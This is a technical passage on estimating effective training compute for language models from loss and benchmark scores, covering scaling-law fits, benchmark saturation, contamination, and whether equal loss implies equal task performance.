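Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, including architecture, optimisation and data selection. Meta then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute needed to reach "a specific level of performance". It concluded that the recipe behind its new model, Muse Spark, could reach the same capabilities as Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

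Meta doesn't specify in its explanation how it measured performance. The word "capabilities" suggests benchmark scores, and Fortune (2026) repeated the claim in those terms. But Meta was comparing pretraining recipes on small models, and researchers often use loss for such comparisons because small models fail most of the difficult benchmarks. The claim could therefore be based on matching loss or matching task performance, and the factor of ten could mean quite different things in the two cases.

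The claim is also about pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that turned Muse Spark into a reasoning model. It describes how efficiently Meta can train, and doesn't directly compare Muse Spark with Maverick as finished products. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation because Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data, as *Life After Llama* notes.

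A different reference model gives a smaller number. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports a gain of 3.3 for Muse Spark over Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The case for tasks

People who use AI models mostly care about what the models can do. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know whether the assistant can fix bugs, and a government worried about dangerous uses wants to know which harmful tasks a model can help with. Neither would learn much from a model's loss on web pages.

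Matching on task performance also counts gains from post-training, which loss-matched estimates usually leave out. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to greater investment in post-training, which an estimate based on the two models' pretraining loss would not count.

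*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that gains from better data and from reinforcement learning aren't really gains in efficiency. This is a reasonable objection to counting them if the goal is to measure how much more the same pretraining compute now achieves. It is weaker if the goal is to measure what a finished model can do, because the user benefits whichever stage of training the improvement came from.

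### The choice of benchmarks

Critics of task matching object that the choice of benchmarks can change which model comes out ahead. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on its overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If scores on each index rise with compute, GPT-6 Astra has more effective compute than Fable 5.1 by the overall index but less by the software engineering one.

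Benchmarks may also differ from the work they are meant to represent. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, criticise GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, for giving models unnaturally detailed instructions. One task asks for a travel itinerary and supplies the details in a prompt of more than a thousand words, though in real life the hard part would be collecting those details from emails and websites. An alternative is to test models on real work, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 when it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own organisation.

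Defenders of matching on task performance can reply that loss requires a similar choice, because someone has to pick the text it is measured on. Researchers can also name their benchmarks before they see the results and publish a separate figure for each one. That prevents them from picking favourable tests afterwards, but it doesn't settle which tests matter, since a hospital and a software company may reasonably want different ones.

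### Training towards the test

Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it much better at anything else, and reinforcement learning makes this easy. Kan and colleagues describe a good benchmark and a good training environment as roughly equivalent, since both consist of tasks and a way to check the answers. A developer can therefore make or buy training tasks that closely resemble a well-known test.

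This can happen without any intention to cheat. Davidson and colleagues found an enormous gain for InstructGPT based on human judges' preferences, which OpenAI had also trained the model to satisfy. They call the figure overly optimistic for that reason.

Epoch AI's newsletter accepts that training towards benchmarks exaggerates progress, but guesses that the effect is fairly small because models do generalise to some extent. Another reply is that large gains also appear when developers don't target the test. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares the Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia model families on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The developers used neither distillation nor data designed to resemble benchmarks. The Gopher models matched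 the other two families' scores with roughly a tenth of the compute.

The HellaSwag comparison shows that a tenfold gain is possible without targeting. It is weak evidence of how much targeting contributes to the scores of recent models, whose developers have far more training data made for specific tasks. A better check is to test the new model and the reference family on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind. If the gain mostly disappears, the original figure applied to the benchmark but not to the wider ability.

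### Leaked questions

A model may also have seen the test during training, because benchmark questions and answers circulate online and developers can collect them by accident. Suppose a model would score 50% on Test A from the invented example without having seen any of the questions, but it has memorised the answers to a tenth of them. Its score rises to 55%, which looks like a 1.6-fold gain in effective compute. On Test B, where scores rise faster with compute, the same leak looks like a gain of only about 1.2-fold.

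Leaks are especially misleading when they affect only one side of the comparison. MMLU came out after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have learned from the finished test, but gpt-oss-20b might have, which would make the gain look too large. If the reference models have seen more of the answers than the new model, the gain looks too small.

The usual remedy is a test that is private or was written after the models were trained. Magic found that some other companies' models had been exposed to AIME, a mathematics competition, so it compared models on 400 private problems instead. Private tests make leaks less likely, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them.

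### Prompts and inference budgets

The same model can get very different scores depending on how researchers use it. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 175-billion-parameter version when only the smaller model had a few solved examples in its prompt. Someone who gave examples to one model and not the other could therefore find a more than 26-fold gain in effective compute, even if both were trained the same way.

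Reference models are particularly sensitive to the choice of prompt because they are often base models, which have had no post-training. Magic considers tests of base models' written answers unreliable for this reason and measures loss instead. A badly chosen prompt lowers the reference family's scores and makes the new model look better than it is.

Task performance also depends on the inference budget, the computation a model can use to answer. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, which writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidates outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version that wrote a thousand, although the larger one took about 100 times as much compute to train.

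Reasoning models differ in how much they write before they answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the models were trained to work at several levels of effort. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that gpt-oss-120b produced 21 million tokens on the benchmarks in its index, about half as many as o3 and a quarter as many as o4-mini at its high setting.

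Researchers can deal with this by fixing the inference budget and choosing the best known prompt for each model. Using the same prompt for every model can put base models at a disadvantage because they don't reliably follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues exclude inference costs from the gain and list them separately. Verification, for example, made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. For someone who needs a single difficult answer, that may cost far less than training a model 26 times as large, but a company that answers millions of questions a day might prefer the larger model.

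## Reading training compute off a benchmark score

A benchmark score's implied compute is the training compute at which the reference family's curve reaches that score. On most benchmarks the curve is S-shaped. In the steep middle, a difference of a few points corresponds to a modest difference in compute, but near the ends, where the curve is almost flat, it can correspond to an enormous difference.

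### Why scores flatten at both ends

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%. Every sufficiently weak model in the reference family therefore scores close to this floor, whether it took 10¹⁸ or 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Guessing doesn't always score exactly one over the number of options, so Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the floor by averaging the scores of ten very small models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. When a model has to write out its own answer, as on GSM8K, the floor is close to zero.

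No model can score more than 100%, and the practical ceiling is usually lower because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the answer key. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, so a score well above the ceiling may mean that the key leaked into its training data.

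### The curve and its inverse

A common formula for such a curve is

P = f + (c − f) × s, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m))) and x = log₁₀ C

P is the score, f the floor, c the ceiling and C the training compute. The logistic function s rises from 0 to 1 as compute increases. The constant m marks the middle of the curve, where the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and b sets how steep the curve is. With b = 2, for example, s goes from 12% to 88% as compute grows a hundredfold.

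Solving for x gives the implied compute:

x = m + (1/b) × ln((P − f) / (c − P))

The fraction compares how far the score is above the floor with how far it is below the ceiling. The equation has a solution only if the score is strictly between the floor and the ceiling.

The derivative of the inverse shows how much an error in the score matters:

dx/dP = 1 / (b × (c − f) × s × (1 − s))

The product s(1 − s) peaks at one quarter in the middle of the curve and shrinks towards zero at both ends. A small error ΔP in the score multiplies the implied compute by about 10^(ΔP × dx/dP).

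The table uses an invented benchmark with a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.95, b = 2 and m = 23. The third column comes from the error formula, and the last column comes from inverting the curve exactly at scores 2 points lower and 2 points higher.

| Score | Implied compute | Factor for a 2-point error | Range for 2 points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 | 0 to 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |
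| 60% | 10²³ FLOP | 1.14 | 8.8 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 80% | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 | 3.7 × 10²³ to 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 90% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 93% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to infinity |

At 60%, the middle of the curve, a 2-point error changes the implied compute by only 14%. At 90%, where the implied compute is about 10^24.3 FLOP, the same error changes it by a factor of about 1.6. At 93%, the formula gives a factor of more than 3, but this understates the upward error, because two more points would put the model at the 95% ceiling, which no finite amount of compute reaches.

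An error of 2 points is ordinary. If a benchmark has 600 questions and a model gets 60% of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is 2 points. At 93% the standard error is only about 1 point, because scores vary less near 0% and 100%. But the curve flattens faster than the error shrinks, so one standard error at 93% changes the implied compute by a factor of about 1.85, compared with 1.14 at 60%. Some of this error cancels if the reference models answered the same questions.

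The effective compute implied by a score also depends on the assumed ceiling, especially when the score is close to it. Suppose a researcher checks the answer key, finds fewer mistakes than expected and raises the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.97, a difference of 12 questions on a 600-question benchmark. If the other constants stay the same, the implied compute for a score of 93% falls from 5.8 × 10²⁴ to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of about 2.2. For a score of 60%, it falls by only 6%.

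### Fitting the curve directly on compute

The simplest way to get the curve is to fit a formula directly to the reference models' compute and scores. Krajewski and colleagues did this for twelve benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. They first rescaled each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as zero:

Q = (P − f) / (1 − f)

They then fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. Its inverse is C = (A / −ln Q)^(1/α). This curve is also S-shaped, but unlike the logistic it leaves the floor abruptly and approaches the ceiling slowly. It assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right, though they also give a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with faulty questions.

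To test the formula, they fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K. Those forecasts are good, but as the invented example shows, an error of a few points in the curve can make the implied compute slightly or very wrong, depending on where on the curve the error falls.

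A direct fit also needs reference models that all split compute between size and data in the same way. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, point out that a model with the best split can use the same number of FLOP as a smaller one trained on far more text. Krajewski and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for their main fit. For other ratios, they replaced the single compute term with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for loss.

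### Fitting in two steps

Small reference models often score at the floor on hard benchmarks, so their scores show no trend to fit. Their losses still improve steadily with compute. Many researchers therefore fit two curves, one from compute (or model size and data) to loss, and one from loss to accuracy.

Bhagia and colleagues tested this method by predicting the scores of two existing models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. To make the predictions, they trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. The first curve predicted a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, measured in bits per byte. The second, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, converted this loss into accuracy. They added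 an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to help fix the upper end of the sigmoid.

The predictions were off by about 4 points on average across eight benchmarks, and by less than 2 points on four of them, including MMLU. When Bhagia and colleagues instead predicted accuracy from size and data in one step, the average error was more than 30 points.

Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite. Their direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger errors to the second curve, which can amplify any mistake in the first. On the ARC-Challenge science test, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than one of their direct curves but predicted the larger models worse.

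How far ahead each group predicted probably explains much of this disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead, from models that already scored clearly above chance. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the performance of two large models that used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest small model. The direct method works well when the reference models have informative scores, and the two-step method is more useful when most of them don't.

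Estimating compute from a benchmark score with a two-step curve means converting the score to a loss and then the loss to compute, and each conversion can magnify an error. On the invented loss curve from the section on pretraining loss, at a loss of 2.125 nats, a model that scores 2 points higher has about 38% more implied compute if those 2 points correspond to 0.02 nats. On a flatter part of the accuracy curve, where 2 points correspond to 0.05 nats, its implied compute is 2.3 times that of the lower-scoring model. A small error in the score can therefore cause a large error in implied compute near the ceiling of the benchmark or the floor of the loss.

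### Smoother scores and hints

Another option is to match models on a score that changes more gradually than accuracy, such as the loss on the correct answers. A model that raises its probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% has improved a great deal, even if it still picks a wrong option every time. Such scores give a usable curve for small models and have no floor set by random guessing.

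Smoother scores also measure something slightly different from accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, a model can become more confident in the right answer but even more confident in a wrong one, so that the loss on the correct answer improves while accuracy falls. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, but it made the predictions for MMLU much worse. For three of the eight benchmarks, ordinary loss on web text predicted accuracy better than the loss on the correct answers did.

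Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying example in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and found their true order by running each one about a thousand times per question. The models' ranking by loss on the reference solutions matched that order no better than chance. On AIME problems, the loss ranking was better but still poor. The models were so close in ability that any measure would have struggled to rank them, but the result suggests that a loss can be smooth and still put models in the wrong order.

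Their own solution is to keep accuracy as the measure and make the test easier by degrees. A model might see the first 30% of a worked solution, for instance, or the whole solution with half the words hidden. Small models that fail every original question can answer some of the easier versions. More hints raise scores in much the same way as more compute, so van Adrichem and colleagues fit one S-shaped curve to both:

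P = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the logistic function, x the logarithm of compute or of model size, and H the amount of help. F, L, A and the three β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the curve for the original test.

The results show that near-floor scores reveal little on their own. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. With hints, the prediction was off by 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

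Random variation in the reference models also adds error. In one version of the method, a stronger model with access to the solution influences each word that the tested model writes. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied this to Delphi, a set of models trained by one recipe with different amounts of compute. The forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points with several training runs at most compute levels, and 10.2 points with only the original run at each level. A reference curve built from single training runs can therefore be wrong by far more than the question-sampling error.

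Using hints requires a correct worked solution to every question, and the formula assumes that a given amount of help is worth the same amount of compute at every scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues find that this assumption holds better for some combinations of models and hinting methods than for others.

### The densing law

The same kind of inversion can produce an effective number of parameters instead of an effective amount of compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

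density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs like a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

Their method uses two steps. The first curve gives the loss of a reference model with N parameters and D training tokens when it predicts the answers to benchmark questions, including the reasoning steps:

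L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

The second is a sigmoid from loss L to score S:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

In this formula d is the floor, c is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, and γ is negative because a lower loss gives a higher score. To find a model's effective parameters, they convert its score into a loss and then the loss into a number of parameters:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

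N̂ = ((L̂ − b × D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

The second inversion needs a fixed amount of training data, D₀, which the paper sets at 1 trillion tokens. Fixing D₀ adds another limit, because no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many parameters it had, could match a score that implies a loss at or below b × D₀^(−β).

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models that had not been instruction-tuned, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. They estimated that the highest density doubles roughly every 3.3 months and named this the densing law. In *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, Tsinghua University later gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025.

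These figures don't measure gains in training efficiency, though they are easy to misread that way. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a density of 2. A reference model with 16 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would match it. By the formula 6ND, the reference model needs 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, while the actual model used 7.2 × 10²³. The actual model therefore has twice the density but a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.13. It is better for its size because its developer used much more compute to train it. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger training sets as well as better data. Density is useful to someone who wants to run a good model on a phone.

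The estimates also depend on extrapolation. The reference models for the first curve had at most 0.8 billion parameters, and most scored no better than chance, so Xiao and colleagues fitted the second curve to other, larger models. Gemma 2 9B, with a density of about 3, has about 27 billion effective parameters, more than 30 times as many as the largest reference model for the first curve has parameters. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers included material resembling the benchmarks in pretraining, which would inflate their models' density.

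### Fitting an upper boundary

Few research groups can afford to train a large reference family, but thousands of published models have benchmark scores. These models were trained with many different recipes, and their scores vary widely even at the same compute. A curve fitted to the average scores would mix good recipes with poor ones.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate the score that only the best models reach at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted a sigmoid

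q(x) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βx)

where x is the logarithm of the pretraining compute of the model's base version, before post-training. They required β to be zero or more, so that the curve never falls as compute rises. The fitted y₀ is the floor, and y₀ + L is the ceiling.

An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the points. To place the curve near the top, Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression, which penalises errors above and below the curve differently. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value, the penalty is

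0.98 × r if r is positive, and 0.02 × |r| if r is negative

A model one point above the curve thus adds 49 times as much to the penalty as a model one point below it. The total penalty is smallest when about 98% of the models lie below the curve and 2% above it, because a small shift of the curve would then raise one group's penalty by about as much as it lowers the other's. The penalty used in practice has a smoothed corner at r = 0, which makes the fit easier to compute.

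Taking the highest score at each level of compute would be simpler but less reliable. The more models people build at one level, the higher the best of them is likely to score, even if nobody's methods improve. A single odd model can also set the maximum. For example, a model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. Such cases have little effect on a curve that allows 2% of models to lie above it.

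At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundaries are 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether about 98% of models released in the following period also fell below the curve, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. The share was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did no better. The boundary stayed fairly steady over time on most benchmarks but rose in mathematics.

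The training compute that this boundary implies for a given score is the amount at which roughly the top 2% of published models do that well. For a score of 56% on MMLU-Pro, it is 10²⁴ FLOP. A typical recipe would need more compute to get the same score, so effective compute is lower when measured against this boundary than against a reference family with an average recipe. The horizontal axis also leaves out post-training compute, and the published models may not be a fair sample of what developers could achieve.

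A benchmark score can't be used to estimate training compute where the boundary is flat, because every amount of compute then corresponds to the same score. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to leading models, including closed ones, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME didn't.

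### Cutoffs, intervals and the largest reference model

Scores near the floor or the ceiling provide little information about compute, so researchers should either drop them or censor them, which means recording only that a value lies above or below some limit. With a 2-point error, the 93% score from the invented benchmark becomes "at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP", which is less precise than 5.8 × 10²⁴ but easier to defend.

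The error formula can set the cutoffs for usable scores. Suppose a researcher expects errors of 2 points in the score and will accept an error of up to a factor of 2 in the implied compute. On the invented benchmark, only scores between about 28.5% and 91.5% meet that standard. A steeper curve or a longer test would widen the range.

The reference models need similar treatment. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were noisy enough to disturb the fit. Any cutoff based on scores favours lucky runs. A model whose true score is 4 points above chance stays in the data only if random error pushes it past 5, which makes the curve slightly too high near the floor. Dropping every model below a certain amount of compute avoids this, and so does censoring, which keeps the low-scoring models but only requires the curve to be below the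 cutoff at each one's compute.

An implied compute figure should also come with an interval. The simplest way to get one is to invert the curve at both ends of the score's interval, as in the last column of the table. This keeps the interval lopsided near the ceiling, whereas multiplying and dividing the central figure by the same factor would not. A fuller interval also includes uncertainty in the curve. To estimate it, researchers can repeatedly resample the questions and the reference models, refit the curve, including its floor and ceiling, and invert it. If a substantial share of the refitted curves never reach the new model's score, the interval has no upper end.

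Finally, the curve does not give a reliable compute figure beyond the largest reference model. Suppose the invented benchmark has four reference models, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²² and 10^23.5 FLOP, the largest of which scores 76%. One researcher assumes the correct ceiling of 95%. Another assumes 100% and refits b and m. The two curves differ by about half a point or less at every reference model, so no realistic amount of testing on those four models would show which is right. For a new model that scores 60%, the curves give almost the same implied compute. For one that scores 93%, the curve with the 95% ceiling gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other gives 1.9 × 10²⁴, a threefold difference due entirely to the assumed ceiling. Both researchers can safely report that the new model's implied compute is more than 10^23.5 FLOP. To estimate how much more, they would need to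 train a larger reference model or use a harder test on which the existing reference models still score above the floor.

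## Does equal loss mean equal performance on tasks?

Loss-matched and task-matched effective compute would always agree if a model's loss determined its score on tasks. This is close to true for models trained on the same data, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. The relationship fails when the training data differ, and it can also fail when developers fine-tune the models before testing them.

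### The condition for agreement

Let ℓ(C) be the reference family's loss at compute C, and s(C) its score on some task. Assume that both curves are continuous, and that more compute always lowers the loss and raises the score. A model M has loss L and score S, both within the range the reference family covers. Its two effective compute figures are

C_loss = ℓ⁻¹(L) and C_task = s⁻¹(S)

The reference family also has a curve from loss to score. To find the score that goes with a loss, look up the compute at which the family reaches that loss, then the score at that compute:

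h(L) = s(ℓ⁻¹(L))

This curve always falls as loss rises. The two effective compute figures agree for every model in a collection of recipes if and only if the same strictly decreasing function relates loss to score for all of those models and for the reference models.

To prove this, suppose the two figures agree for M, and call their common value C. Then L = ℓ(C) and S = s(C), so S = h(L). If the figures agree for every model, then h gives every model's score from its loss. Conversely, suppose a single function H gives every model's score from its loss. H also gives the reference models' scores, so it must equal h. Then S = h(L) = s(C_loss), and applying s⁻¹ to both sides gives C_task = C_loss.

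The curve relating loss to task score can differ between tasks and can have any shape, as long as it has no flat stretch. A score on a flat stretch would correspond to many different losses.

On the invented loss curve and benchmark from earlier sections, a reference model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a loss of 2.125 nats and scores 60%. Suppose a model from another recipe has the same loss but scores 70%. Its loss-matched figure is 10²³ FLOP and its task-matched figure is about 2 × 10²³. For small departures from the curve,

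log₁₀(C_task / C_loss) ≈ (S − h(L)) / g

where g is the number of points the reference family gains from a tenfold increase in compute. In this example g is about 35 points.

### Models trained on the same data

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether models of different sizes perform equally well on tasks when their loss is equal. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and saved a copy of each roughly every 43 billion tokens. They gave every copy twelve tests, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and word problems. On each test, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss, so a large model early in its training scored about the same as a smaller model that reached the same loss later. They also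 trained 28 other models separately, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and found much the same pattern.

On four of the tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues use this pattern to define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. When a model's loss is above 2.2, its effective compute can be estimated from its loss, but its scores on these tests give no usable estimate.

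A harder test is to forecast the scores of larger models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. The number of training tokens per parameter ranged from 5 to 640. For each collection they fitted

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where Err is the average error rate on 17 tasks, L is the loss on one fixed validation text, and ε, k and γ are constants. They fitted the curve to models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, which together took about a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter model they wanted to predict. The forecasts of average error were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true value for the three collections.

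Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, with errors of 26% to 82% on HellaSwag. They could have failed because the formula had the wrong shape, even if the scores depended only on loss. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) fitted a related formula to single tasks and found that it overestimated error on HellaSwag because it couldn't represent weak models guessing at random.

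The result for the average also has limits. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one small model already scored 10 points above chance on each. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. An accurate forecast of the average also supports the condition only for the average, because two models with equal loss could have equal average scores while one was better at reading and the other at arithmetic.

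The most recent of these experiments changed the training text slightly. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from one collection, Dolma-3. Some models saw the same documents many times, and others saw paraphrases written by another language model. Qin and colleagues plotted performance on each task against loss on held-out Dolma-3 documents. For every task, the runs fell on a single curve, regardless of model size or how the text was reused.

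This is good evidence that repetition and paraphrasing don't change the relation much. But the paraphrases came from the same documents, so the subject matter hardly changed. The models were also too small to do better than chance on tests such as GSM8K. On those tests, Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and a loss is easier to predict from another loss than accuracy is.

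Architecture has little effect on how loss on general text relates to loss on tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to tasks, and measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves. The architectures included both a transformer (Llama) and a non-transformer (Mamba). Changing the architecture gave an area of 0.02 and changing the tokeniser 0.01, compared with 0.22 for changing the training data.

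A researcher who changes only the architecture can therefore expect the gain in loss to be a fair guide to the gain on tasks. This comparison covered only dense architectures, however, and mixture-of-experts models are a harder case. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point to earlier work in which adding layers during training changed the relation between perplexity and accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured the gains from growing models this way by matching loss, so the gains on tasks could be different.

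### Models trained on different data

Two models trained on different data can have the same loss but clearly different strengths. The table shows results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues for three Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. C4 is a collection of web pages, FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, and The Pile (here without its copyrighted parts) is a mixture of many sources. Lower is better in every column.

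| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Loss on C4 text | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.7 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

The models trained on The Pile and C4 have almost exactly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the C4 model is better on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, and the Pile model is better on MMLU. This is unlikely to be chance variation between two training runs, because the same reversal appears in the Llama models and in slightly smaller versions of both architectures. By contrast, a Llama model trained on The Pile has losses of 3.26 on HellaSwag and 4.46 on MMLU, almost the same as the Mamba model trained on The Pile.

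These are losses on the correct answers, and models of this size would get few MMLU questions right. The table therefore shows that the training data change what a model predicts well, but not how much the difference would affect a larger model's score.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same dependence on data with a larger set of training collections. They trained 528 models on six collections, 88 on each, using the same architecture throughout. For each collection and task they fitted a curve of the form

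L_task = K × (L_train − E)^κ + E_task

where L_train is the model's loss on its own kind of training text, E is the floor of that loss, E_task is the lowest task loss that training on this collection can reach, and K and κ are constants. The curves fitted well, and they also predicted models trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest ones in the fit. But each collection had its own curve.

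The fitted loss floor on HellaSwag is 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, which consists entirely of code. By a rough calculation from the same fits, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reaches a loss of 2.48 with about 10²⁰ FLOP. If the fits are right, a model trained on StarCoder could never exceed about 10²⁰ FLOP of effective compute on HellaSwag, measured against FineWeb-Edu models, even though its effective compute on code could grow without limit.

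This is an extreme case, since few people would use a pure code model to answer questions about everyday life. It also depends on floors that Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider very hard to estimate. The fitted floors for the four broad collections of mostly ordinary text were much closer together, between 2.08 and 2.12. But HellaSwag may be an easy case for such collections, because most large collections of web pages describe everyday events. The MMLU column above shows much larger differences.

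Some changes to the data matter less. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) spent part of a fixed compute budget on synthetic data, such as sequences of nested brackets, before training on ordinary text. Spending the whole budget on ordinary text gave validation losses at least as good and did as well or better on most of the tasks, with exceptions only at the smallest budget. But the synthetic data took up at most a tenth of the compute, so the models had mostly learned from the same text. Stern and colleagues also cite a concurrent study at larger scale that reports benchmark gains from synthetic data without claiming an improvement in validation loss.

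### Why the data matter more than the architecture

A model's loss on the answers to test questions largely determines its score, because a loss of ℓ on the correct answer means the model gives that answer a probability of e^(−ℓ). But as Du and colleagues point out, pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in a huge body of text, most of which have nothing to do with any particular test.

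Suppose half of the validation text is prose and half is mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.4 on the prose and 1.6 on the mathematics, and another has 2.2 and 1.8. Both have an average loss of 2.0, but the first will probably do better on a mathematics test.

When researchers scale up a single training recipe, the losses on prose and mathematics fall together in a fixed relationship, so the average loss roughly determines the loss on each. Putting more mathematics in the training data changes this relationship, and the same average then goes with a lower loss on mathematics. Architectures such as Llama and Mamba seem to show nearly the same relationship when trained on the same data, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open why.

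### Equal loss before fine-tuning

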